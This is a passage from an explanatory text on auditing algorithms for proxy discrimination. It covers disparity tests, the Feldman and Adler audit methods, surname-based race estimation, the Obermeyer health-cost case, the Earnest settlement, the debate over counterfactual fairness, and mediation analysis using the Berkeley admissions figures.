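The coefficient b measures the difference between groups that remains after controlling for the listed factors. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, cite the best-known example of why such factors matter. Overall graduate admission figures at Berkeley suggested a bias against women, but women had applied disproportionately to departments that admitted fewer people.

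The result depends on which factors the auditor chooses, as the bank's approval rates show.

| Applicants compared | Plain rule: Blue | Plain rule: Green | Masked rule: Blue | Masked rule: Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| North only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| South only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| High interest only | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Low interest only | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

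Adjusting for district makes the plain rule's 60-point gap disappear, because the bank treats everyone in a district alike. An auditor who accepted district as a legitimate factor would have cleared the feature that produced the gap.

Under the masked rule, the overall approval rates are equal, but the bank approves 80% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green ones among those with high interest, and 20% of Blue applicants and 80% of Green ones among those with low interest. A regression with a single coefficient for group would average these two gaps to zero, so the auditor has to let the effect of group vary with interest to find them.

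Outcomes can look even between groups overall but differ within subgroups. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, describe this as a version of Simpson's paradox and note that an auditor can find the differences by looking at the right subgroup. Finding that subgroup is easy with two inputs, but 20 yes/no inputs produce more than a million combinations. Most of these contain too few cases to compare, and some will show large gaps by chance.

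The 1978 guidelines also discourage the search, because the agencies usually act only when overall results differ. Exceptions include requirements that courts have already found unrelated to the job, such as a minimum height.

Equal totals therefore do not rule out proxy use. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity, and not everyone accepts it as a standard of fairness.

### Justifying a disparity

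Courts consider legitimate factors after they find a disparity. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan describes the traditional approach in American lending law. A lender may keep a practice with a disparate impact if it serves a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory practice could meet.

Fagan imagines a bank that is forbidden to consider marital status. Its model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status, these two facts lose all their predictive power, so they were proxies for divorce. The bank could still argue that they help it control credit risk. But it would have a less discriminatory way to control that risk if a record of military service, which in this example is unrelated to marital status, predicted default equally well and led the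 bank to lend to even one more divorced applicant.

This approach avoids having to decide what a proxy is by checking whether a better model exists. But finding a better model is difficult, and Fagan notes that the burden generally falls on the applicant, who may have no access to the lender's data. Defining business need broadly also makes more disparities defensible.

### Predicting the trait from the inputs

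Feldman and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to rule out disparate impact without seeing the model, so they connected the four-fifths rule to how accurately anyone could guess a person's group from the inputs.

The balanced error rate measures the accuracy of guesses about which of two groups a person belongs to. It is the share of each group guessed wrong, averaged across the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 0.

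Let p be the selection rate of the favoured group and q that of the protected group. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess that every successful applicant belongs to the favoured group and every unsuccessful one to the protected group. This guess is wrong for 1 − p of the favoured group and q of the protected group, so the balanced error rate is

(1 − p + q) / 2.

If the model fails the four-fifths rule, q is at most 0.8p, which means that p is at least 1.25q. Substituting this gives an error rate of at most

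1/2 − q/8.

The decisions of a model with disparate impact therefore always contain some information about people's groups, and that information must come from the model's inputs. The auditor trains the best possible classifier to predict group from those inputs. If its error is above 1/2 − q/8, no model that uses the same inputs and selects a share q of the protected group can fail the four-fifths rule.

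At the bank, a guess based on district is wrong for 20% of each group, so the error rate is 0.2. This is below the limit for both the plain rule (0.475) and the masked rule (0.4375), so the auditor can certify neither, even though the masked rule's ratio is a perfect 1. The test measures what the inputs make possible, which the previous section called capacity, not what the model does with them.

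Feldman and colleagues tried the method on the New Haven firefighters' exam results, the Adult census records and a set of 1,000 German credit records. They gradually altered each dataset to make the protected attribute harder to predict, and trained three kinds of classifier on the altered versions. Almost every dataset that passed the test produced models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. The few exceptions were very close to the limit, and Feldman and colleagues think errors in estimating q explain them.

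The guarantee assumes that nobody could build a better classifier than the auditor's. It also weakens as selection becomes rarer. If an employer hires 1% of applicants from the protected group, the limit is 0.49875, and an auditor would need an enormous sample to tell an error rate just above it from one just below. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the group without intending to hire them, which lowers the group's hiring rate. And since thousands of inputs together will reveal almost any trait, a short application form is more likely to pass the test than a modern lender's data.

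### Removing the trait's traces from the inputs

Feldman and colleagues offer a way to repair data that fail the test. They rank people within each group on each input, then give people of the same rank the same new value, halfway between the two groups' values at that rank. In one invented example, a man with an exam score of 500 ranks as high among men as a woman with 750 ranks among women, so both receive 625. The score then no longer reveals a person's sex, but the order of candidates within each sex stays the same.

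A model trained on the repaired Adult data predicted income almost as well as before. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. On the German records, where the protected attribute was whether someone was over or under 25, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired inputs were useless for predicting credit.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses this repair to audit a finished model. The auditor removes a trait's traces from all the other inputs, runs the altered data through the unchanged model, and measures how much its accuracy falls. This can be done even if the trait is not one of the model's inputs and the auditor cannot see inside the model. If the model was inaccurate to begin with, Adler and colleagues recommend counting how many of its decisions change instead.

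They first tested the method on artificial records in which column B was always twice column A, and column C was A with the sign reversed. They trained a decision tree that used only A. An earlier method, which scrambles one column at a time, lowered the tree's accuracy to 50% when it scrambled A but had no effect when it scrambled B or C. With the new method, removing the traces of B or C lowered accuracy to 53%, because A carries the same information.

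By the scrambling method, sex and race had no measurable influence on the predictions of a decision tree trained on the Adult data. But when Adler and colleagues removed the traces of sex from the other inputs, 13% of the predictions changed, and removing the traces of race changed 8%.

At our bank, we remove the traces of group by giving both groups the same share of Northerners, 50% instead of 80% and 20%. This changes the recorded district of 30% of people. Under either rule, changing someone's district reverses the decision, so 30% of decisions change. This test therefore detects the masked rule, which comparing approval rates did not.

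A large effect does not prove that the model uses a proxy. In the sickle cell example, removing the traces of race would also alter the genetic test results and make the diagnoses unreliable.

The method can also miss a proxy because it adjusts one input at a time. In the earlier example, a person belonged to the protected group exactly when facts A and B differed. Neither fact alone predicts membership, so the procedure would leave both columns unchanged and find no influence, even if the model combined the two facts to identify members of the group and refused them for their membership. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they cannot guarantee to remove all of a trait's influence.

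### When nobody has recorded the group

All these tests require each person's group, which auditors of lenders usually have to estimate from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where each group lives:

P(group | surname, place) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

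Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are Green, and one of them lives in the bank's North district. For Green, the product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and for Blue it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that the person is Green is therefore 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. The formula assumes that within each group, surname and place of residence are unrelated.

The auditor can then either assign each person to the more likely group or count them partly in each. Both choices can distort the comparison. For example, if the auditor knows only people's districts and treats every Northerner as Blue and every Southerner as Green, the plain rule appears to approve 100% of Blue applicants and 0% of Green ones, instead of 80% and 20%. This exaggerates the gap because the auditor estimates each person's group from the same information the bank uses to decide.

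Counting each Northerner as 80% Blue and 20% Green gives the correct rates for the plain rule, but it fails when the decision depends on group in a way that district does not capture. If the bank approved every Blue applicant and refused every Green one, the weighted estimates would be 68% for Blue applicants and 32% for Green ones. The ratio would be 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the plain rule, so outright discrimination would look milder. A bigger sample would not correct either error.

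### Health costs and health needs

The most influential audit of this kind had patients' own reports of their race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. The software did not use race. It gave each patient a risk score, and those above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a care programme. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

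Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a comparison of selection rates would not have suggested bias against them. The researchers instead compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the program had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified.

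The problem arose because the program's developers had trained it to predict future medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

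The cost variable that people often call a proxy in this case stood in for health, not race. The error was in the target, so deleting inputs that revealed race would not have corrected it. The researchers could find the error only because they had an independent measure of what the score was supposed to represent. An auditor of a lending model may not have one, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

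### The Earnest settlement

In the lending case, a regulator objected to an input that Earnest, an American student loan company, used to score applicants for loan refinancing. Until September 2017, the score included the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a given college default. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted.

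In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that the variable affected both approvals and loan terms, that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for it, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

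The agreement gives no approval rates, ratio or significance test, so outsiders cannot judge how large the disparity was. It also gives no evidence on whether the default rate would still have predicted repayment in a model that included race, which Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on. A college's default rate may reflect its students' incomes and job prospects as well as their race. Earnest's staff chose the inputs and their weights by hand, so training did not produce this variable. The case shows that a state can act on a disparity in outcomes without establishing whether the feature behind it is a proxy.

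Under the agreement, Earnest may no longer use the default rate or a college's rank as inputs. It must test its lending models every year and keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and the decision, along with the repayment history of any loan. An auditor needs these records to compare outcomes, but the list does not include the applicant's race.

### The legal position in late 2026

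American federal agencies are moving away from disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, and the Education Department has rescinded its rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file workforce reports. According to its agenda, as reported by the National Law Review, the EEOC expected to withdraw its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue whatever the agencies do. States can also enforce their own laws, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has advised since 2024 that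 existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. EU law forbids indirect discrimination unless the defendant can justify it, but sets no four-fifths threshold. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

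## Asking what the decision would have been for a person of another group

Approval rates describe groups, but an applicant whom the bank turns down may want to know whether it would have approved the same person as a member of the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) turns that question into a test. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, taking into account everything else that difference would have caused to change.

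A test of counterfactual fairness changes the person's group in a causal model of the world, works out what else would have changed, and gives the decision model the altered inputs. Editing only a group field would not be enough, because any model without that field, including the bank's, would pass automatically. A Blue applicant who had been Green all along might well live in another district, and the bank's model uses district.

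### The definition and its three steps

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts about a person, and Ŷ the model's decision. U stands for the person's background factors, meaning influences on X that nothing else in the causal model affects. A set of equations then states how A and U together produce X. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible decision y,

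P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side is the probability of decision y for a person with records x who belongs to group a. The right side is the probability of the same decision for the same person, with the same background factors, if they had belonged to group a′. The definition uses probabilities because a person's records rarely reveal their background factors exactly.

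The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from their actual records.
2. Change the protected attribute and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute everything that the attribute affects, and then the decision.

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the test with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars for reasons unrelated to aggression, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race.

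In a simple linear version, X = A + U and Y = U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, U is aggressiveness, X is a score for liking red cars, and Y is the driver's expected claims. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3. The first step gives U = 3 − 1 = 2. The second changes A to 0. The third gives a new score of X = 0 + 2 = 2.

An insurer that never sees race has to predict claims from X alone. If the two groups are equal in size and U has a variance of 1, its best straight-line prediction rises by 0.8 for each point of X. If the driver had belonged to the other group, their predicted claims would have been 0.8 lower, so the model is unfair even though it has no race field. An insurer that uses both X and A gets the formula X − A. This gives 2 for the driver in either group, because subtracting A cancels the effect of race on X.

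Editing only the race field reverses the result for both models. The model without the field always passes, because its inputs don't change. Changing A while X stays at 3 raises the result of the formula X − A from 2 to 3, so the formula fails the test and overestimates how aggressive the driver is. Under American law, though, an insurer that used the fair formula would invite a claim of disparate treatment, since race is one of the formula's inputs.

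Adding race to the inputs does not always make a model counterfactually fair. In another of the paper's examples, segregation puts people of different races in different neighbourhoods, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. Here neighbourhood affects the recorded outcome, and a model that predicts arrests from both race and neighbourhood is counterfactually unfair.

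### Predicting law-school grades

The most direct way to build a fair model is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not affect, but most datasets contain few of them. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It recorded each student's race, sex, earlier grade-point average, law-school entrance exam score and average first-year grade, which the models had to predict. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all of the academic measures, so they could not use any of those measures directly.

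They built two fair models. For the first, they assumed that a hidden factor, which they called knowledge, influences all three academic measures and is independent of race and sex. They inferred each student's knowledge and predicted the first-year average from that alone. For the second, they predicted the earlier grades and the exam score from race and sex, and kept only the difference between each student's actual and predicted results. For comparison, they trained one model on everything and another on everything except race and sex.

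| Model | Inputs to the prediction | Error on new students |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, differences | Parts of the grades and exam score that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair, knowledge | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Compared with the full model, the two fair models had about 5% and 6% higher root-mean-square error, a measure of how far predictions typically fall from the true value.

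To check the two ordinary models, Kusner and colleagues assumed the knowledge model was true and used it to generate students' records, both with their actual race and sex and with one of these changed. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made almost no difference, because in the fitted causal model sex had very little effect on grades and exam scores.

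These results show how the test behaves if the causal model is right. They are not evidence that a single quantity called knowledge exists, or that it is spread equally across groups. Kusner and colleagues write that the equations in such a model are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable.

### The bank under two causal models

The bank example shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Suppose that group influences where people live but not their interest in a loan, and that nothing else influences both group and district. At least two causal models then fit the bank's records perfectly.

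In the first, one fixed factor determines where a person would live as a member of either group. Give everyone a number from 1 to 100 that stands for everything else that affects where they live. A person would live in the North as a member of the Blue group if their number is 80 or less, but as a member of the Green group only if it is 20 or less. Someone with the number 50 would live in the North as Blue and in the South as Green. Changing group would move everyone numbered 21 to 80, which is 60% of people.

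In the second model, changing a person's group means picking their district again at random, regardless of where they live now. The chance of the North is 80% for Blue and 20% for Green. A change of district reverses the decision under either of the bank's rules, so the table below applies to both.

| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Different decision, fixed factor | Different decision, fresh draw |
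|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, North | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Blue, South | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Green, North | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Green, South | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 68% |

The test catches the masked rule, which equal approval rates had hidden. But if the plain rule refused a Blue Southerner, an auditor could not tell them whether their group had made any difference. It made none if the factor is fixed, but if the factor is drawn afresh, there is a 20% chance that the bank would have approved them as Green.

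More data would not settle which figure is right. The records show where the members of each group live, but each person is observed in only one group, and that would be true even in an experiment that assigned groups at random. Under other causal models with the same arrows, the overall figure could be as high as 100%, if everyone who would live in the North as Blue would live in the South as Green and vice versa. It could not be below 60% under any of them, so both rules fail whichever model is true.

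That conclusion still depends on the direction of causation between group and district. If the groups were religions, and people tended to adopt the religion of their district, changing someone's religion would not change where they live. Both rules would then be counterfactually fair, even though the records would be the same.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, the older standard of equal selection rates. They prove two theorems, the first of which is that every counterfactually fair model has demographic parity. If decisions depend only on background factors that are distributed alike in every group, the decisions must be distributed alike too. The plain rule's approval rates of 80% and 20% would then be enough to show that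 it is unfair.

Their second theorem is that any model with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. For the masked rule, the proof defines a person's "merit" as the rule's own output, which is 1 if it approves them and 0 if it refuses them. Half of each group has a merit of 1, so merit is independent of group and can serve as a background factor. The modified rule approves everyone with a merit of 1. Changing a person's group doesn't change their merit, so the decision stays the same.

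The proof works because Rosenblatt and Witter start with only a decision model and choose the causal model themselves, as they acknowledge. At the bank, a person's "merit" depends partly on their district. If group affects where people live, it also affects their "merit", whatever an auditor calls it.

Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original definition, generalizes this objection in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He argues that the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. His counterexample is a model that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the model has demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's standing in their own group and the standing they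 would have had in the other. If the correlation is 1, someone one standard deviation above average in one group would also be one standard deviation above average in the other. If it is 0.5, they would on average be only half a standard deviation above. Nobody can observe this correlation, for the same reason that nobody can tell whether 60% or 68% is correct in the bank example.

Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair that gives the same value to people who have equal rank within their own groups. If the repair is meant to treat each person as their counterpart in the other group, it relies on the same hidden assumption.

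Under the masked rule, parity misses decisions that depend on a person's group. With the fixed factor, changing the group of 100 Blue applicants would move 60 of them to the South. Thirty of these would lose a loan and thirty would gain one, so the approval rate would stay at 50%. Kusner and colleagues had warned that a rule with no average effect could still treat half of a population much worse because of their group and the other half much better.

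Silva also disputes that the first theorem holds outside the simplest cases. A counterfactually fair model may use a fact that is correlated with the protected attribute but is not one of its effects, even if doing so makes approval rates unequal. For example, a mother's race influences her child's race but is not an effect of it. If only the applicant's own race is protected, a lender could base decisions on the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this wrong should protect the mother's race as well. Silva adds that the definition does not require this protection and that people must judge whether to add it.

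In practice, the simpler standard may still do well. Rosenblatt and Witter used the law-school data and two other datasets to compare the three approaches from the original paper with simple methods that adjust scores for parity. Two of the simple methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects to part of the comparison. Rosenblatt and Witter replaced the approach that uses only unaffected facts with a model that merely leaves out race and sex, because they argued that unaffected facts hardly ever exist. Kusner and colleagues had used that model as an example of unfairness.

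### What a failed test shows

The mother's race example shows that the test can miss a proxy that only correlates with the attribute. The test can also flag decisions that involve no proxy in the ordinary sense, such as the sickle cell diagnosis, because a patient of another race would have had other ancestors and so a different chance of carrying the allele. Failing the test shows that the attribute affects the decision by some route. Deciding whether that route is acceptable requires separating direct from indirect effects.

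Even a perfectly accurate prediction can fail this test. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers did not hire them. Group membership is then a cause of default, so a lender that refused exactly those who would default would be treating people differently because of their group.

A lender could answer that the risk is real, and that a loan the borrower cannot repay does not help the borrower. Silva considers this a better criticism than most of the technical ones, but replies that it assumes the borrower must bear most of the cost of failure. Governments or charities could share that cost, for example through tax incentives for banks that lend to people disadvantaged by prejudice. This is a policy argument, and a lender without such support would still face the losses.

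### The objection that race is not a separable cause

All of these calculations assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex and keep the person. Some statisticians have long denied this on the principle of "no causation without manipulation": nobody can assign a person a different race at the moment of a decision. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a different objection, which would stand even if such a change were physically possible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend it to the causal diagrams used in computer science. In outline, it runs as follows:

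1. On the counterfactual view, a decision discriminates by race if an otherwise identical person of another race would have received a different one.
2. For that comparison to make sense, race must be able to change while everything else relevant about the person stays the same. In a causal diagram, it must be possible to alter one arrow without disturbing the others, a condition called modularity.
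3. Race and sex are social categories. Patterns of housing, schooling and work, and shared beliefs about who belongs where, are part of what makes them the categories they are. They are not separate effects of a trait in the body.
4. If we change race and hold all of this fixed, we change only its outward signs, such as skin colour. If we change the patterns themselves, the category no longer means what it did.
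5. The counterfactual therefore does not isolate an effect of race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the third and fourth premises with religion. Attending Mass is part of what Catholicism is, but a diagram might show it as an effect, with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would then allow every Catholic to attend a Saturday service at a temple instead, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. They argue that men's tendency to apply to mathematics departments is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

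They also compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but we would not call the rejections discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in social life depends on earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait like this, we would have no special reason to forbid decisions based on it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and someone who thinks of race as mainly a matter of ancestry or appearance will reject it. Premise 1 also fits Kusner and colleagues' method imperfectly, because they recompute everything the attribute affects instead of holding the rest of the person fixed. Their method still requires modularity and background factors that mean the same thing in either group. For example, the "knowledge" in their law-school model has to be something a student would have had to the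 same degree as a member of another race.

Kusner and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. Silva likewise argues that race's complexity does not prevent us from treating particular aspects of it as causes. These arguments answer the older complaint about manipulation better than they answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection that each aspect of race has its effects only because of its connection with the rest.

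A defender could also point out that an audit concerns one applicant at a time, and that imagining one Green person as Blue doesn't change the society around them or what either group means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from their group's pattern, as Catholics who skip Mass do. But they reply that a causal diagram is supposed to describe how the categories work in general, and that individual cases matter only as evidence of this.

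If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the figures of 60% and 68% do not measure anything real. But that does little to help the bank's case, because if living in the North is part of what it means to be Blue, a rule based on district may already be a rule based on group. They argue that a moral theory has to determine whether an action is discriminatory, and that the line between a trait and its supposed effects cannot settle this.

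### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The usual reply is to keep the applicant the same and vary what the decision-maker perceives. Kohler-Hausmann credits the clearest version to James Greiner and Donald Rubin. In their version, the subject of the experiment is the employer or police officer, and the cause is the race they perceive at a particular moment, which a researcher can change. In one well-known design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Kusner and colleagues similarly describe such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, its perception. An auditor can do the same with a language model by editing the cues to race in a text.

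This makes the question answerable, but the experiment measures only the effect of a signal and leaves out all the ways race affected the applicant before the encounter. If segregation determined where someone lives, the comparison still treats their address as a given.

That is a large omission for proxy detection. At the bank, the only cue to a person's group is their district. Editing the district would confirm that the model uses it, which nobody doubted. An auditor would need other evidence to connect district with group.

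Critics also doubt that the perception of race can be varied on its own. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject the reply by Kusner and colleagues because people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. They argue that an auditor must say what race is before trying to change it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite experiments in which names associated with Black people also led participants to form beliefs about income and criminal record. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for income removes part of the effect under study.

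Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of American prosecutors by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that Black and white people with similar arrest files were charged at similar rates and concluded that perceived race had little effect. They argue that prosecutors can still see two people with identical files differently because of race. Having no earlier arrests is more surprising, and may count for more, in someone from a group that the police arrest more often. If both people were arrested in the same largely Black neighbourhood, the white person's presence there is unexpected.

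Neither Kohler-Hausmann nor her co-author wants to abandon such experiments. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that résumé studies give good evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with those qualifications deserve the same response. Agreement is harder to find in other cases. For example, a man and a woman with the same résumé might apply for a job wearing the same skirt, and the employer might hire only the woman. They match on every recorded fact, but whether the employer discriminated depends on what we think workplaces may fairly expect men and women to wear.

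## Tracing the path from trait to decision

The test of counterfactual fairness treats every route from a protected attribute to a decision alike, but people find some routes more objectionable than others. Most would object if a fire service rejected a woman because she is a woman, and far fewer would object if it rejected her for failing a strength test that more women than men fail. Mediation analysis measures how much of an attribute's influence goes through each route. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. At the bank, district is a mediator between group and decision.

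### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let A be the protected attribute, which changes from a reference value a₀ to another value a₁. M is the mediator, and Y is the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y(a₁) is the decision a person would receive if A were a₁, and M(a₁) is the value their mediator would then take. With E for the average over everyone,

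Total effect = E[Y(a₁)] − E[Y(a₀)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[Y(a₀)].

The total effect is how much the decision changes when the attribute changes and everything else responds to that change. The direct effect is how much the decision changes when the attribute changes but each person keeps the mediator they had. The indirect effect is how much the decision changes when the attribute stays the same but each person gets the mediator they would have had in the other group.

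Pearl matches the direct effect in hiring to a question an American appeals court posed in 1996: would the employer have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same"? If employers had no way to learn an applicant's sex, only the direct effect would disappear, and the indirect effect predicts the gap that would remain. Likewise, deleting the sex column from a model's inputs removes only the direct effect.

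Two causal routes can work against each other. In Pearl's medical example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. A study of the pill's total effect could therefore miss the harm.

An attribute's total effect is still useful for judging whether a model made matters worse. Binkyte and colleagues propose comparing the total effect on the model's decisions with that on the earlier human decisions.

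### The Berkeley admissions figures

The University of California, Berkeley, received more than 12,000 applications for graduate study in 1973. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, to which 2,691 men and 1,835 women applied. The table shows what share of the men and what share of the women applied to each department, and what share of each group the department admitted.

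| Department | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

Here sex is the attribute and department is the mediator. If no unmeasured factor influences any two of sex, department and admission, Pearl's definitions reduce to sums over the departments m:

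Direct effect = Σ (E[Y | a₁, m] − E[Y | a₀, m]) · P(m | a₀)

Indirect effect = Σ E[Y | a₀, m] · (P(m | a₁) − P(m | a₀)).

With men as the reference group, the direct effect is the gap between women's and men's admission rates in each department, averaged over the departments men applied to. The indirect effect applies men's admission rates to women's choices of department. The results, in percentage points, are as follows.

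| Change | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From man to woman | −14 | +7 | −14 |
| From woman to man | +14 | 0 | +21 |

The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the opposite change, which here is 7 − 21 = −14. The effects would add up in a linear model, where the direct effect is the same in every department, but at Berkeley it varied. Department A admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men, and 31% of the men but only 6% of the women applied there. The 20-point gap therefore dominates the direct effect when departments are weighted by men's applications and hardly matters when they are weighted by women's.

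The solution to the University of Pennsylvania exercise weights each department by its share of all applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Depending on the weights, the direct effect is 0, 4 or 7 points in women's favour, none of which suggests that the departments favoured men. Department choice still lowered women's admission rate by 14 points, and whether that was fair depends on why they applied where they did.

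### Hidden common causes

These figures would be wrong if some unrecorded fact influenced both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose department A treated men and women identically, admitting 90% of strong applicants and 50% of the rest. If 80% of the women who applied were strong but only 30% of the men were, it would have admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men, which are the recorded rates. The 20-point gap would then come entirely from the difference in applicants' strength.

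A common cause of the attribute and the decision can also hide the attribute's effect on the decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes began the year with low scores and the same share of those whose classes began with high scores. But classes in rich areas tend to start with higher scores, and the system also uses the area in its decisions. After adjusting for area, the chance of dismissal is 13% for a teacher given a low-scoring class and 4.4% for one given a high-scoring class. An auditor without a record of the area could not have made this adjustment.

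Estimating natural effects requires a further assumption that no experiment can check. Y(a₁, M(a₀)) is the outcome a person would have if they were treated as a member of one group but had the mediator value they would have had as a member of the other, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Auditors must assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the mediator value someone would have in one group is unrelated to the outcome they would have in the other at any given value of the mediator.

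### Forbidden paths

Most decisions involve more than one mediator. Suppose the bank also sets credit limits. It gives 3,000 to anyone in the North and a further 5,000 to anyone with a steady income. As before, 80% of Blue people and 20% of Green people live in the North, and 60% of Blue people and 40% of Green people have a steady income. The average limit is 5,400 for Blue customers and 2,600 for Green ones. Of the 2,800 difference, 1,800 comes through district and 1,000 through income.

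Each part is a path-specific effect:

E[Y(a₁ along the chosen paths, a₀ along all others)] − E[Y(a₀)].

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as a trait's effect on a decision along causal paths that people have judged impermissible. In its example, a construction agency knows each applicant's sex, number of children and result on a strength test. Sex is allowed to influence hiring through the strength test, but not directly or through the number of children. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test might be forbidden too. If people forbid every path, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

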